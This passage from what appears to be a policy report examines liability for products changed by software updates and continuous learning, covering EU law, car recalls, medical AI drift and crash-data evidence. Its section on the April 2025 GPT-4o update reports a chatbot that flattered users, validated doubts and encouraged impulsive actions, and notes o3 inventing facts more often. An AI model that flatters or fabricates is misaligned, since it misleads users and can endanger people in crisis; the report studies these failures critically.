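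Strict checking can lower performance because good updates have to wait for proof. When every proposed update was a large improvement, the policy that capped errors averaged 75.3 percent sensitivity over the period, against 79.0 percent for approving everything. Refusing all updates was much worse. In a simulation where the maker retrained its software on a growing body of data, refusing updates kept sensitivity at 57.4 percent, while every other policy ended above 95 percent.

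These simulations use invented makers, so they show how bio-creep can happen but not how often. They also assume a fairly stable world. When which version was better kept changing with the conditions, the capped policy did slightly worse on average than leaving the original alone. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that safeguards of this kind are guaranteed to control errors only if the data stay statistically alike over the whole period.

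The FDA's recommended change control plans already include comparison with both the original device and the latest version. European law is less clear. The liability directive refers to a product's "original performance" and the "initial" risk assessment, which suggests that a court should compare the tenth update with the robot as first sold. But the article also refers to "a modification", and a maker will argue that the tenth update on its own changed almost nothing. The better reading is that the update that finally takes the robot beyond the initial risk assessment is the substantial modification, since otherwise the maker could avoid the rule by splitting its changes into small updates.

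For high-risk AI, Schnurr suggests that the EU could periodically check whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification, though he warns that this would add to companies' work. Feng and colleagues propose something similar on statistical grounds, with experts reviewing a device thoroughly every couple of years and an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

### Changes that nobody decides to make

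Recital 40 of the liability directive also covers substantial modifications "due to the continuous learning of an AI system", and treats the product as newly supplied when the modification actually happens. Unlike an update, such a modification has no clear date, and nobody chooses when it happens.

The robot that scalded its owner changed gradually. In early March it nudged a paper napkin aside, by the middle of the month it was sweeping away plastic cups, and in April it pushed the kettle. Under the directive's test, the modification happens when an unforeseen change in behaviour first increases the risk. That was probably some day in late March, when the robot would have pushed a hot kettle if one had been in its way. Nobody noticed, because the counter held only cups that day. A court might have to use the first incident it can date, which could be the accident itself.

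Moving the start of a ten-year claims period by a few weeks rarely matters, but a robot may keep learning for years. If a robot sold in January 2027 develops a dangerous behaviour in 2034, claims could remain possible until 2044. An identical robot sold the same month that never developed the behaviour would be free of claims from January 2037. Owners and insurers could not tell the two apart by model, age or software version.

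Expecting the robot to learn does not mean that the maker foresaw the change. As with a broad forecast, the maker must have assessed what the robot might learn. If it had assessed sweeping and judged it safe, it would have foreseen the change, and the ten-year period would not restart even if that judgement was badly wrong.

Another difficulty is that the safety regulation's test, where it applies, excludes changes that consumers make for their own use. A maker could argue that the household modified the robot by training it, so the modification was not substantial. This argument is unconvincing when a family has merely left plastic cups on a counter, but more plausible when an owner deliberately teaches the robot a new task. The regulation doesn't specify who makes a modification when a product learns. If courts widely accept the maker's argument, recital 40 will have little effect on products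 in the home.

### The owner who trains the product

Training a robot at home doesn't make its owner a manufacturer. Under the liability directive, a person who modifies a product counts as its manufacturer only if they then supply it, or put it into service, in the course of business.

Her own fault can still reduce her compensation. Cooking with small children in the house isn't a fault. But suppose the robot's app lets her reward behaviour she likes, and she rewards the robot twenty times for knocking cups to the floor because she finds it funny. If the robot then breaks her wrist while reaching for a cup, a court could reasonably award her less. The court might reduce her award less if a child had pressed the button, because under recital 31 the uses a maker should foresee include children's predictable behaviour.

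If the robot injures a visitor, the maker owes the visitor full compensation, whatever the owner taught the robot. National law may let the maker recover part of that money from the owner. This division seems sensible because the visitor doesn't have to work out who taught the robot what, and a maker that lets customers train its product can limit what they teach it.

### Outsiders who alter a product

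Another company's legal position depends more on how its change reaches the robot than on what it changes. For example, a software firm might write a defective stair-climbing program for the robot.

- If the robot's maker offers the program as part of its product, an injured person can claim the full amount from either company.
- If the owner downloads it without the maker's consent, the software firm is liable for its program but doesn't become the manufacturer of the robot.
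- If a workshop installs the program for her, the workshop probably isn't the robot's manufacturer either, since it alters the robot on her behalf and gives it back to her.
- If a dealer buys used robots, installs the program and sells them, the dealer counts as the manufacturer of the modified robots. A dealer that only repairs them does not.

The dealer's position is the clearest, and it is fair because the dealer chose the change and profits from it. The workshop's position is harder to justify. The workshop may do exactly the same work as the dealer, but someone who falls over the robot because of a bad installation would probably have to prove that the workshop was careless.

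Under the AI Act, a customer can become the legal provider of a system it bought. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. If the original assessment covered none of this, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and needs a new assessment. Smaller changes are harder to classify. For example, lowering the shortlist cut-off with a setting the vendor provided can still change who gets an interview.

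The original provider then generally has to give the retailer the information and technical access it needs for the new assessment. But, as Schnurr points out, the Act doesn't appear to require the retailer to tell the provider about the modification, so the provider may keep sending updates it has tested only on the system it originally sold.

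## Whether updates leave products safer

A maker could test whether an update makes its product safer by sending the update to a random half of its customers and comparing injuries between the two halves. Companies run such trials to find out which version people prefer, but seldom publish results about safety. The public evidence is mostly counts of repairs, complaints and recalls, with some experiments and studies of old records.

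### How many owners get the repair

Most recall repairs require a trip to a workshop, and many owners never make it. According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), 61 percent of the vehicles that major carmakers recalled between 2010 and 2022 had the remedy by the fifth quarterly report. For recalls from 2018 to 2022 in which the oldest car was at most three years old, the figure was 84 percent. This second figure is the fairer comparison for over-the-air recalls, because cars that can receive such updates tend to be new. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) gives average completion rates for all vehicles of 67.0 percent for recalls begun in 2023 and 73.4 percent for those begun in 2024.

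Over-the-air recalls have higher completion rates. NHTSA officials told the GAO that the rates were very high but gave no figure. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* gives the rates for individual recalls after eight quarters. Three over-the-air recalls covering 1.78 million Teslas reached between 96.5 and 99.3 percent. One by Volvo reached 99.5 percent and one by General Motors reached 95.4 percent.

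NHTSA warns against comparing recalls, since the cars differ in age and some repairs have to wait for parts. Comparing recalls within one company avoids part of the problem. In the same list, two Tesla recalls that needed a mechanic, one to check front seat belts and one for loose seat bolts, had completion rates of 87.4 and 74.3 percent. The cars were fairly new and their owners had chosen the same brand, so software updates probably have higher rates largely because owners don't have to book an appointment.

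Surveys of owners support this explanation. In 2018, 40 percent of owners gave inconvenience as the main reason for ignoring a recall, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). One manufacturer found that about 45 percent of owners with unrepaired cars might not be receiving its letters. An over-the-air update can reach a car even if the letter has gone to an old address.

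The table shows how many vehicles makers recalled with a remedy that was at least partly over the air.

| Maker | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 11,728 | 3,738,144 | 2,569,151 | 5,098,363 | 679,242 |
| Ford | 0 | 128,552 | 6,769 | 391 | 2,365,332 |
| General Motors | 312,469 | 1,078,843 | 60,154 | 471,140 | 147,444 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1,636,688 | 242,722 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
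| Fiat Chrysler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,033,433 | 0 |
| Volvo | 0 | 0 | 27,457 | 17,409 | 837,771 |
| Others | 3,620 | 37,865 | 17,894 | 168,892 | 375,098 |
| Total | 1,964,505 | 5,226,126 | 2,681,425 | 6,789,628 | 4,404,887 |

Vehicles recalled for remote updates made up about 7 percent of all recalled vehicles in 2021, 23 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025. Tesla accounts for 57 percent of the five-year total, so the high completion rates come largely from one company that has been updating its cars remotely for more than a decade. Ford may not reach the same rates for the 2.4 million vehicles it recalled this way in 2025, especially if some of them also need a visit to a dealer.

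### Repairs that makers had to repeat

Completion rates don't measure whether a remedy worked, as the Autopilot recall illustrates. NHTSA also can't verify how many vehicles were repaired, because that count comes from the manufacturer.

In May 2025 Volvo recalled 413,151 cars because the screen might not show the picture from the rear camera. By December, 92.56 percent of them had the new software, but the repair had failed. Volvo had to recall the same cars again to install different software, and the completion rate went back to zero, according to AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*. The two recalls account for nearly all of the 837,771 vehicles counted for Volvo in 2025, so a failed repair can make over-the-air recalls look twice as common.

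Polestar, a sister company of Volvo, has recalled its Polestar 2 three times for a similar camera fault. The third recall, in September 2025, covered 27,816 vehicles, including cars that had already received an earlier remedy. That recall was still on NHTSA's list of recalls without an available remedy in February 2026.

Ford's trouble with fuel injectors was more dangerous, because a cracked injector can leak fuel and start a fire. Ford's first recall, in 2022, covered 521,746 vehicles and offered only new software, which may limit the damage from a cracked injector but can't repair it. By the eighth quarterly report, 86.2 percent of the vehicles had received the software, normally a good result, but Ford issued four more recalls. The fifth recall, in June 2025, covered 694,271 vehicles and was the first to include replacement injectors, although Ford still had no remedy available in February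 2026.

An update can also break something that worked. AutoSoftToday describes an over-the-air update to the anti-lock brakes of Ford's electric Mustang Mach-E that caused some cars to lose power brake assistance. A driver can still stop a car without it, but has to press the pedal much harder.

It is hard to estimate how often software repairs fail. AutoSoftToday counts 232 software recalls in 2025, of which 31, or 13 percent, repeated an earlier one. These figures come from a consultant's analysis of NHTSA's data, and some of its totals conflict. It gives 45 repeat recalls both for the whole industry and for Ford alone.

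Even an accurate count wouldn't show how likely a new repair is to fail. Some of the 31 recalls corrected repairs from earlier years, and other repairs made in 2025 may later turn out to be faulty. The count also includes dealer-installed software and leaves out routine updates, which far outnumber recalls. NHTSA classes over-the-air recalls and repeat recalls as high-risk and monitors them more closely.

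### Sudden braking in 695,000 Teslas

How often a fault occurs after an update is a better measure of whether the update works. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating about 300 complaints that Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y sometimes braked sharply for no apparent reason. Tesla released updates early that year to deal with the problem. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters. NHTSA announced on 2 July 2026 that it had closed the case, noting that the cars had stayed in their lanes and had not slowed enough for the vehicle behind to hit them.

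This is a strong example for those who think makers should be free to change products after sale. The maker repaired the fault within months without anyone having to visit a workshop, and the reports almost stopped. The updates quite likely helped, because the fall was so large and the investigation covered the same model years throughout.

The complaints don't prove that Tesla's updates reduced unexpected braking. NHTSA's closing summary of its investigation, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the agency in all. If the yearly figures count the same kind of complaint, about 800 must have arrived between the opening of the investigation and the end of 2023, mostly after Tesla had sent out the updates. News of the investigation may have prompted owners to report older incidents, or perhaps the first updates didn't work and later ones did.

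Complaints can fall for reasons unrelated to a repair. Owners who have complained once may not bother again. Drivers learn where their car tends to brake and keep a foot over the accelerator there, and some stop using the system. Regulators also tend to open investigations when the number of complaints is unusually high, so it would often fall afterwards even if the maker did nothing.

A controlled comparison would need cars with the old software and cars with the new on the same roads in the same months. Tesla could have made this comparison while the update was rolling out, by counting sudden braking events per million miles in each group. The summary also lists 25,731 reports from the manufacturer, more than 20 times the number of complaints to the agency. Without the dates of those reports and the distance the cars drove, nobody outside the company can calculate the number of reports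 per mile before and after the updates.

Electrek reports that NHTSA found 159 incidents among millions of uses of Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature and decided that six over-the-air updates had dealt with them. The low rate suggests that the feature was never very dangerous, but it doesn't measure how much the updates improved safety. Tesla evidently still had something to correct after the first five.

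### Recalls of medical software

The strongest evidence that changes cause faults is old. The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those (79 percent), the maker had introduced the fault by changing the software after first selling the device. The figures, which the agency published in its 2002 guidance on software validation, help explain why it is wary of unreviewed changes.

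The risk of a typical software change can't be worked out from the FDA's figures, because the FDA counted only changes that led to a recall. If makers altered their software 1,000 times in those years, 192 recalls would mean that about one change in five led to a recall, but if they altered it 100,000 times, the rate would be about one in 500. Testing methods have also improved a great deal since the 1990s, though makers now send updates much more often.

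A more recent study of AI devices, published in 2025 by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues, is less specific about updates. The researchers examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, accounting for 109 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation.

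The number of early recalls suggests that many of the faults were there from the start. If so, updates would fix them, and slow approval would keep patients waiting. But the study didn't compare devices before and after particular updates, and an update can also introduce a new fault within a year.

The other 890 devices may not all have been safe, since a recall requires someone to notice a fault. Publicly traded companies sold about half the devices but were responsible for more than 90 percent of the recalls. Their products may be worse, but the companies may also have more customers and better systems for finding faults.

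### When leaving the software alone makes it worse

A maker that never updates its product avoids introducing new faults through updates, but the product can still become less accurate as conditions change. Sharon Davis of Vanderbilt University and colleagues showed this in 2017 with seven models that predict which hospital patients will develop acute kidney injury. They trained the models on patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions over the next nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but their estimates of that risk were increasingly too high.

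The distinction matters in a hospital if the software sounds an alarm whenever a patient's predicted risk exceeds 20 percent. It will raise more and more false alarms, even though its makers could truthfully report that it ranks patients as well as ever. A doctor who simply treats the ten patients with the highest scores needs only the ranking. The study covers a long period and a large health system, but the researchers tested the models on old records, so it can't show whether any patient was harmed.

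Drift can also happen within weeks. At 24 American hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Andrew Wong of the University of Michigan and colleagues studied a widely used alert system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35 percent, but daily alerts rose by 43 percent. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its alerts in April 2020.

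Wong and colleagues counted alerts without checking how many were correct. Some of the extra alerts were surely justified, because hospitals had postponed routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But nurses had to respond to all of the extra alerts, even though the software's maker had changed nothing.

In 2025 Vallijah Subasri and colleagues published a study of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. They monitored the incoming data and retrained a model when the data no longer resembled what it had learned from, which improved its predictions during the pandemic. This is good evidence that an update can correct such drift, although the researchers worked with past records and didn't use the retrained model on a ward.

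Retraining can also make a model worse when people have successfully acted on its predictions. Suppose a model warns that a patient is likely to die, so doctors treat her early and she survives. Her record now pairs alarming test results with survival. A new version trained on thousands of such records will underestimate the danger of those results. Akhil Vaid of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. After one round of retraining, models that predicted deaths lost between 9 and 39 percent of their specificity, their ability to avoid flagging low-risk patients.

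The size of that loss depends on assumptions about how often doctors follow the advice and how well the treatment works, so it may be smaller in real hospitals. But any maker that retrains on data from its own customers should worry about the mechanism. The usual test, which checks the new version against recent records, may miss the problem because those records contain the same distortion.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

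On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could endanger someone in a mental health crisis. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

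That May, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of what its tests had missed. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Waymo's school bus fault had a similar origin.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests and gave the update to a small group of users, who appeared to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that could stop a release measured flattery, so the company relied on the good results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

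The trial with users came close to the ideal comparison of an old and a new version, but it measured what pleased users rather than what harmed them. People tend to enjoy flattery, at least for a few days, so such a trial will favour a model that flatters. A randomised trial can show that an update is safer only if the company measures harm, and harm from a chatbot may take months to appear in a few vulnerable people.

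OpenAI withdrew the update within days, faster than any regulator could have acted, and supporters of letting companies change products freely can cite this as evidence. But OpenAI was lucky that the fault was so easy to see, because many of ChatGPT's millions of users posted examples of its absurd praise. If the model had instead become slightly worse at recognising suicidal users, people would not have posted such examples, and the fault would have been harder to notice.

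### Comparing one model version with the next

Outside researchers can put the same questions to two versions of a model, as Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did in 2023 with the March and June versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 84 to 51 percent, and the share of its computer code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent. The share of sensitive questions it answered directly also fell, from 21 to 5 percent, but OpenAI probably considered that an improvement.

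Many people took the results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected that the researchers had measured behaviour rather than ability. For example, the June version often put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure even if the code was correct. The first version of the prime-number test used only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent. The researchers later added composite numbers, which produced the figures above.

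The objection to the measurement is fair. But if a business's software passed GPT-4's code straight to another program, that program would have stopped working in June, whether the model had lost an ability or only changed how it tended to respond.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its o1 model with o3 for paying ChatGPT users. On the company's own test of questions about people, o3 answered accurately 59 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for o1, but it also made things up 33 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent. OpenAI said both rates rose because o3 made more claims overall.

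The change helps users who check every answer, because the model attempts more questions, but it leaves those who take the answers on trust worse off, because the number of invented facts has doubled. A single accuracy score would have shown only the improvement. Both models are well over a year old, so the figures can't be used to judge current ones.

### People who have learned the old faults

People get used to a product's mistakes. A nurse may know that a monitor raises false alarms whenever a patient coughs, and a driver may know that a car misjudges one particular bend. An update can make the product more accurate overall but still surprise them with new mistakes in situations where they have learned to trust it.

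Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and gets 800 right. The radiologist who uses it has learned which kinds of scan it gets wrong, so she reads those 200 herself. If she makes no mistakes, together they get all 1,000 right. An update then fixes 150 of the program's 200 errors but introduces 100 new ones, raising its score to 850. The radiologist still checks the same 200 scans and trusts the program on the rest, so she misses the new errors. Patients now get the right reading on only 900 scans, even though the program has become more accurate.

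Gagan Bansal of the University of Washington and colleagues measured this effect in 2019. They paid people online to play a game that involved deciding whether objects on a production line were defective. A computer gave advice, and players could learn which visible features of an object meant the advice was likely to be wrong. Partway through, the researchers replaced the computer's model with a more accurate one. Players did better after the update if the new model made mistakes on the same kinds of objects as the old one, but worse if it made mistakes on different kinds, even though its advice was right more often.

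The experiment is convincing about cause and effect because the researchers controlled where the program made mistakes. It is less informative about hospitals or cars because the objects were simple and the players saw the right answer after every decision, so they could relearn quickly. A radiologist may wait months to find out that she missed something, and might go on trusting the program in the wrong places until then.

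Bansal and colleagues also proposed a measure of compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. For the scans it would be 700 out of 800, or 87.5 percent. When they retrained models on larger sets of records about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, the models became more accurate but often made many new mistakes. This was a side effect of ordinary training, which improves overall accuracy without taking into account which mistakes users already know.

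A maker can reduce new mistakes by penalising them more heavily during training. In the researchers' tests, this often made the new version much more compatible with little loss of accuracy. The maker could also tell users where the new version is likely to fail. The FDA's recommended labels for AI devices describe each change and the device's current performance. This information helps, but the radiologist couldn't have learned about the 100 scans from an overall score.

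## Proving which version caused the harm

Researchers can compare two versions of a program as long as somebody still has both, but an injured person may not be able to. If the neighbour with the scalded foot gets to court 18 months after the accident and the maker sends an update every fortnight, her robot will have received 39 updates. Her children have also moved on from plastic cups to glasses, and the robot has stopped sweeping things aside, so an expert who examines it will not see that behaviour.

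Even if an injured consumer switches the product off on the day of the accident and leaves it off, it may install all the updates it has missed when an expert switches it on again.

### What an expert would need

To work out why the robot pushed the kettle, an expert would need at least five things, and the owner controls few of them.

| What someone has to keep | Who usually has it | How it gets lost |
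|---|---|---|
| Software version | The maker | The maker deletes old versions or can no longer run them |
| Configuration, such as the arm's speed setting | The robot and the maker | The owner or the maker changes a setting |
| Learned state, meaning what the robot has picked up in this home | The robot, sometimes with a copy on the maker's servers | The robot keeps learning |
| Sensor input, such as camera pictures from just before the accident | The robot, which may send clips to the maker | The robot records over it |
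| Version of any remote model | The company running the service, which may not be the maker | The company replaces the model |

The version number alone wouldn't be enough, since the two neighbours' robots shared it. Even an expert with all five items might not be able to repeat the accident, because some models' outputs are partly random and can differ for the same input. A log of the robot's decisions would help.

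Someone who has the device may still be unable to read its data. Fortune (2018) reported that after a fatal Tesla crash in California in 2018, the car's data were in a format that only the company could access. The EU's Data Act now gives owners a right to much of the data their connected products generate. But it generally excludes information that a company has derived from those data, so the robot's owner might get its sensor readings but not what the robot learned from them.

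### One claimant under the EU directive

Article 10 of the European Union's liability directive requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several rules make this easier. Suppose the maker placed the robot on the market in January 2027, the kettle fell in April, and the owner sues in October 2028.

She first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A medical report and a phone video of the robot sweeping cups off the counter would probably be enough. Under Article 9, the court must then order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. She could ask for the tests of the February update, the log of the arm's movements and complaints from other owners. The court can also require the maker to present the material in a form she can understand. The maker can ask for her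 evidence too, including any videos of her encouraging the robot.

Under Article 10(2)(a), the court presumes that the robot was defective if the maker fails to disclose required evidence, even if the failure wasn't deliberate. But if the maker's servers erased the learned settings in May 2027 as a matter of routine, the maker can argue that it no longer has them at its disposal and so hasn't failed to disclose anything. The wording supports that argument. The claimant might then have to rely on national rules about lost or destroyed evidence, which vary.

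A second presumption applies if a product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. Under Recital 46, this includes products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. This could help someone hurt by a car that lacks a required recorder. It probably won't help the robot's owner, because no EU rule clearly requires a household robot to log how it moves its arm. The recital also fits less well when the product made a log and someone deleted it, because it refers to products without the means to log.

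The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Tipping hot water over someone's foot looks like an obvious malfunction, although the maker may reply that the arm worked perfectly and did what it had learned to do. If the court finds that it was an obvious malfunction, the claimant doesn't have to identify a version. American courts sometimes draw similar conclusions. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded, preserving the state's presumption of a defect.

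Suppose none of these presumptions applies, and the maker discloses everything it has, but she can't interpret the millions of lines of log data. Under Article 10(4), if she still faces excessive difficulties, particularly because of technical complexity, she only has to show that a defect was likely, and the court must then presume it. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and she doesn't have to explain how the robot's software works to show that she faces such difficulties. Complaints from forty other owners whose robots began pushing full pans after the February update would make a defect likely.

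The claimant must still prove that the defect caused the scald. Under Article 10(3), the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of the defect, as a scald is for a robot that pushes hot containers. Under Article 10(4), the court can also presume causation if it is likely but too difficult to prove.

### How the maker can answer

The maker can rebut each of these presumptions. It could run the April software with the saved settings and camera pictures, and show that the robot had stopped before a child knocked the kettle over. It could also show that the robot recognised hot containers reliably, or dispute that her difficulties were excessive. All of this would be much harder if the maker had not kept the software, settings and pictures.

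Good records can clear a manufacturer of blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Tesla driver in a fatal Texas crash had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

The exact version matters less under the EU directive than it did under the old law. It still matters if the remote model belonged to another company, or if the parties disagree about whether an update started a new ten-year period. In the United States, the version can decide the case because courts usually judge a product by its condition when it was sold. The directive has no equivalent of the American rule against using later repairs to prove a defect.

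### Records the law already requires

Since July 2024, every new car in the EU has needed an event data recorder, which saves data such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. EU law lets authorities use the data for accident research and forbids the recorder to store anything that identifies the car or its owner, so it wasn't designed for private claims. In the US, carmakers can choose whether to fit a recorder, but any they fit must meet a federal standard. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, decided to lengthen the required pre-crash recording from five seconds to 20.

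These recorders show what a car did but not necessarily which driving software it was running. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, is more useful because it requires approved cars to record when the system switches on or off and when it prompts the driver to take over. It must also be possible to identify the software present at each event.

High-risk systems under the AI Act will have to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers, and the businesses that use the systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. But someone injured by a defective product normally has three years to sue under the liability directive, so the logs may have been lawfully deleted by the time she sees a lawyer. Providers must keep the technical documentation longer, for ten years after placing the system on the market.

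Medical device makers keep records of design changes, and the device identification systems in the EU and the United States can record a software version. A hospital can therefore find out which software version a monitor was running when it missed an emergency, provided someone recorded the identifier at the time.

None of these rules clearly requires anyone to save what an individual unit has learned. An AI Act log may show that a system gave an unusual answer without preserving the settings that produced it. The rules require even fewer records for the kitchen robot. The Cyber Resilience Act will require connected products to record internal activity relevant to security, but users can opt out, and the records needn't include a habit unrelated to security, such as sweeping cups aside.

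### Missing data in the Autopilot investigation

NHTSA can demand data from carmakers, yet it couldn't assess every crash in the investigation that led to the Autopilot recall. It reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, most of them for reasons other than missing data. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) classes 131 crashes as indeterminate, about 14 percent of all those reviewed, and four of the 131 were fatal. In another 165 the other vehicle was at fault, and 81 were unrelated or happened without Autopilot fully on. The remaining 112 involved a test version of Tesla's more advanced driving software or fell into a miscellaneous group.

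The figure of 131 understates how much data was missing. Investigators studied video, recorder data and logs in depth for the 446 earlier crashes, but they could work out how long the hazard had been visible in only 109 of the 143 in which the front of the Tesla hit something. For the 510 later crashes, they relied mainly on Tesla's written descriptions and had video and logs for only some. They called a slightly smaller share of the later crashes indeterminate, 13 percent compared with 15, but this may mean only that they classified crashes on thinner evidence.

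In 59 of the 109 crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. In most of those, a recorder that saves only five seconds would have missed the hazard's first appearance. This is a good argument for the longer American recording.

Other crashes never reached the company. Tesla mostly receives crash data when an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deployed in only 18 percent of the crashes that American police recorded in 2021. The car also needs a phone signal and a working antenna to send the data. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter that a severe crash can destroy this equipment, so the missing cases may include some of the worst. Most household products are monitored less closely than a Tesla, so accidents involving them will probably leave less evidence.

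### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The lawsuit over the 2019 crash in Key Largo shows that evidence can be hard to get even when it exists. The car compressed its video and sensor data into a file called a snapshot and sent it to Tesla. Starting in May 2023, lawyers for Dillon Angulo and the family of Naibel Benavides Leon asked for the crash data. Tesla searched its servers for files linked to the car's computer or the trip, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

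According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the lawyers got the car's computers in August 2024 from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot, which had also been on Tesla's servers all along, and found proof that the company had received it after the crash.

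The car had marked its own copy of the file for deletion once Tesla confirmed receiving it. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla later suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker helping the plaintiffs objected strongly, because the computer might have updated its software and overwritten the evidence, and he worked from a copy of its data instead.

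His reconstruction showed the car detecting the parked vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116. At roughly 62 mph, the car was then a little under two seconds from the vehicle and about 1.3 seconds from the pedestrian. Tesla argued that the video proved an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs said it proved the car should have warned the driver. The jury still had to decide who was to blame, but without the data it would have had to guess what the car had detected.

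The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found that the company had been negligent but that there wasn't enough evidence of intent. She ordered it to pay the costs of recovering the data but refused to punish it by deciding the case against it, partly because the plaintiffs had everything three months before the trial. In another case that October, a Florida state court found that Tesla had deliberately disregarded orders to produce documents, as CleanTechnica (2025) reported.

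In August 2025 the jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that jurors should never have heard about the missing file, since a company's handling of data after a crash can't make a car defective. That reasoning is logically correct, and the accusation of a cover-up may well have angered the jury. The EU directive accepts the unfairness of holding withheld evidence against a maker because few claimants would ever see the evidence if makers could withhold it without consequence.

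In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla and argues that the verdict will deter makers from adding new safety features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

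### Trade secrets, privacy and storage

Makers worry that disclosure will expose their trade secrets. A robot's training data and test results may be worth more than its motors, and they would be useful to a competitor. Under Article 9, courts must consider this risk when they decide what disclosure is necessary and proportionate, and they can order measures to keep the material confidential. For example, a court might let an independent expert run the April software and answer questions about it without giving the owner a copy. This protects the maker well, but other families with the same robot may never learn what the expert found.

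The privacy objection is harder to answer, because the pictures needed to explain the scald also show the owner's children and guests. EU data protection law forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. A robot could record over its pictures continuously and save the last 30 seconds only when something goes wrong, much as a car's recorder does. The saved clip could stay on the robot until the owner or a court asked for it. But a robot that doesn't recognise a hot kettle may not notice that it has scalded anyone, so the owner would also need a button to save the recording.

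The cost of storage depends on what the maker has to keep. If each version of the software takes up 10 gigabytes, ten years of fortnightly updates come to 2.6 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, and the maker needs only one set for all its robots. If each robot also saves 50 megabytes of learned settings before every update, it needs 13 gigabytes over ten years, less than a cheap memory card holds. The saved settings could be two weeks old at the time of an accident, but they would be far more useful than those in the robot 18 months later.

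Continuous video, however, would take up 730 gigabytes a year for each robot, assuming two hours of video a day at one gigabyte an hour. A maker with a million robots could reasonably refuse to store that much.

Remote models are harder to preserve because the product's maker may have no copy. The maker would have to persuade the company that runs the service to keep each old model working, or at least to log which model answered each request. A large carmaker can probably get that into a contract, but a small robot company may have to accept the service's standard terms.

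## Whether liability makes firms update more or less

Once injured customers can prove which update hurt them, a maker can protect itself by sending better updates or fewer of them. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal for the new liability directive, predicts better updates, arguing that makers who are liable both for updates and for failing to update will invest in safety after the sale. The opposite prediction is that makers will update less, disconnect old products early or leave the market.

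Either prediction can come true, depending on which harms the maker has to pay for.

### One update under three rules

Suppose a new type of kettle becomes popular, and a company's kitchen robots mistake it for an empty jug. Nobody could have foreseen this when the company sold the robots. Unless the company updates them, the robots will scald 50 people at a cost of €20,000 per person, or €1 million in total.

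An update costs €200,000 to write and send, and it will probably cause ten new injuries, or €200,000 of harm. For another €50,000, the company can test the update in real kitchens and cut the new injuries to four, or €80,000 of harm. Sending the update is worth €300,000 to the company in good reviews and future sales, whether or not it does the testing. For now, assume that everyone with a valid claim is paid in full.

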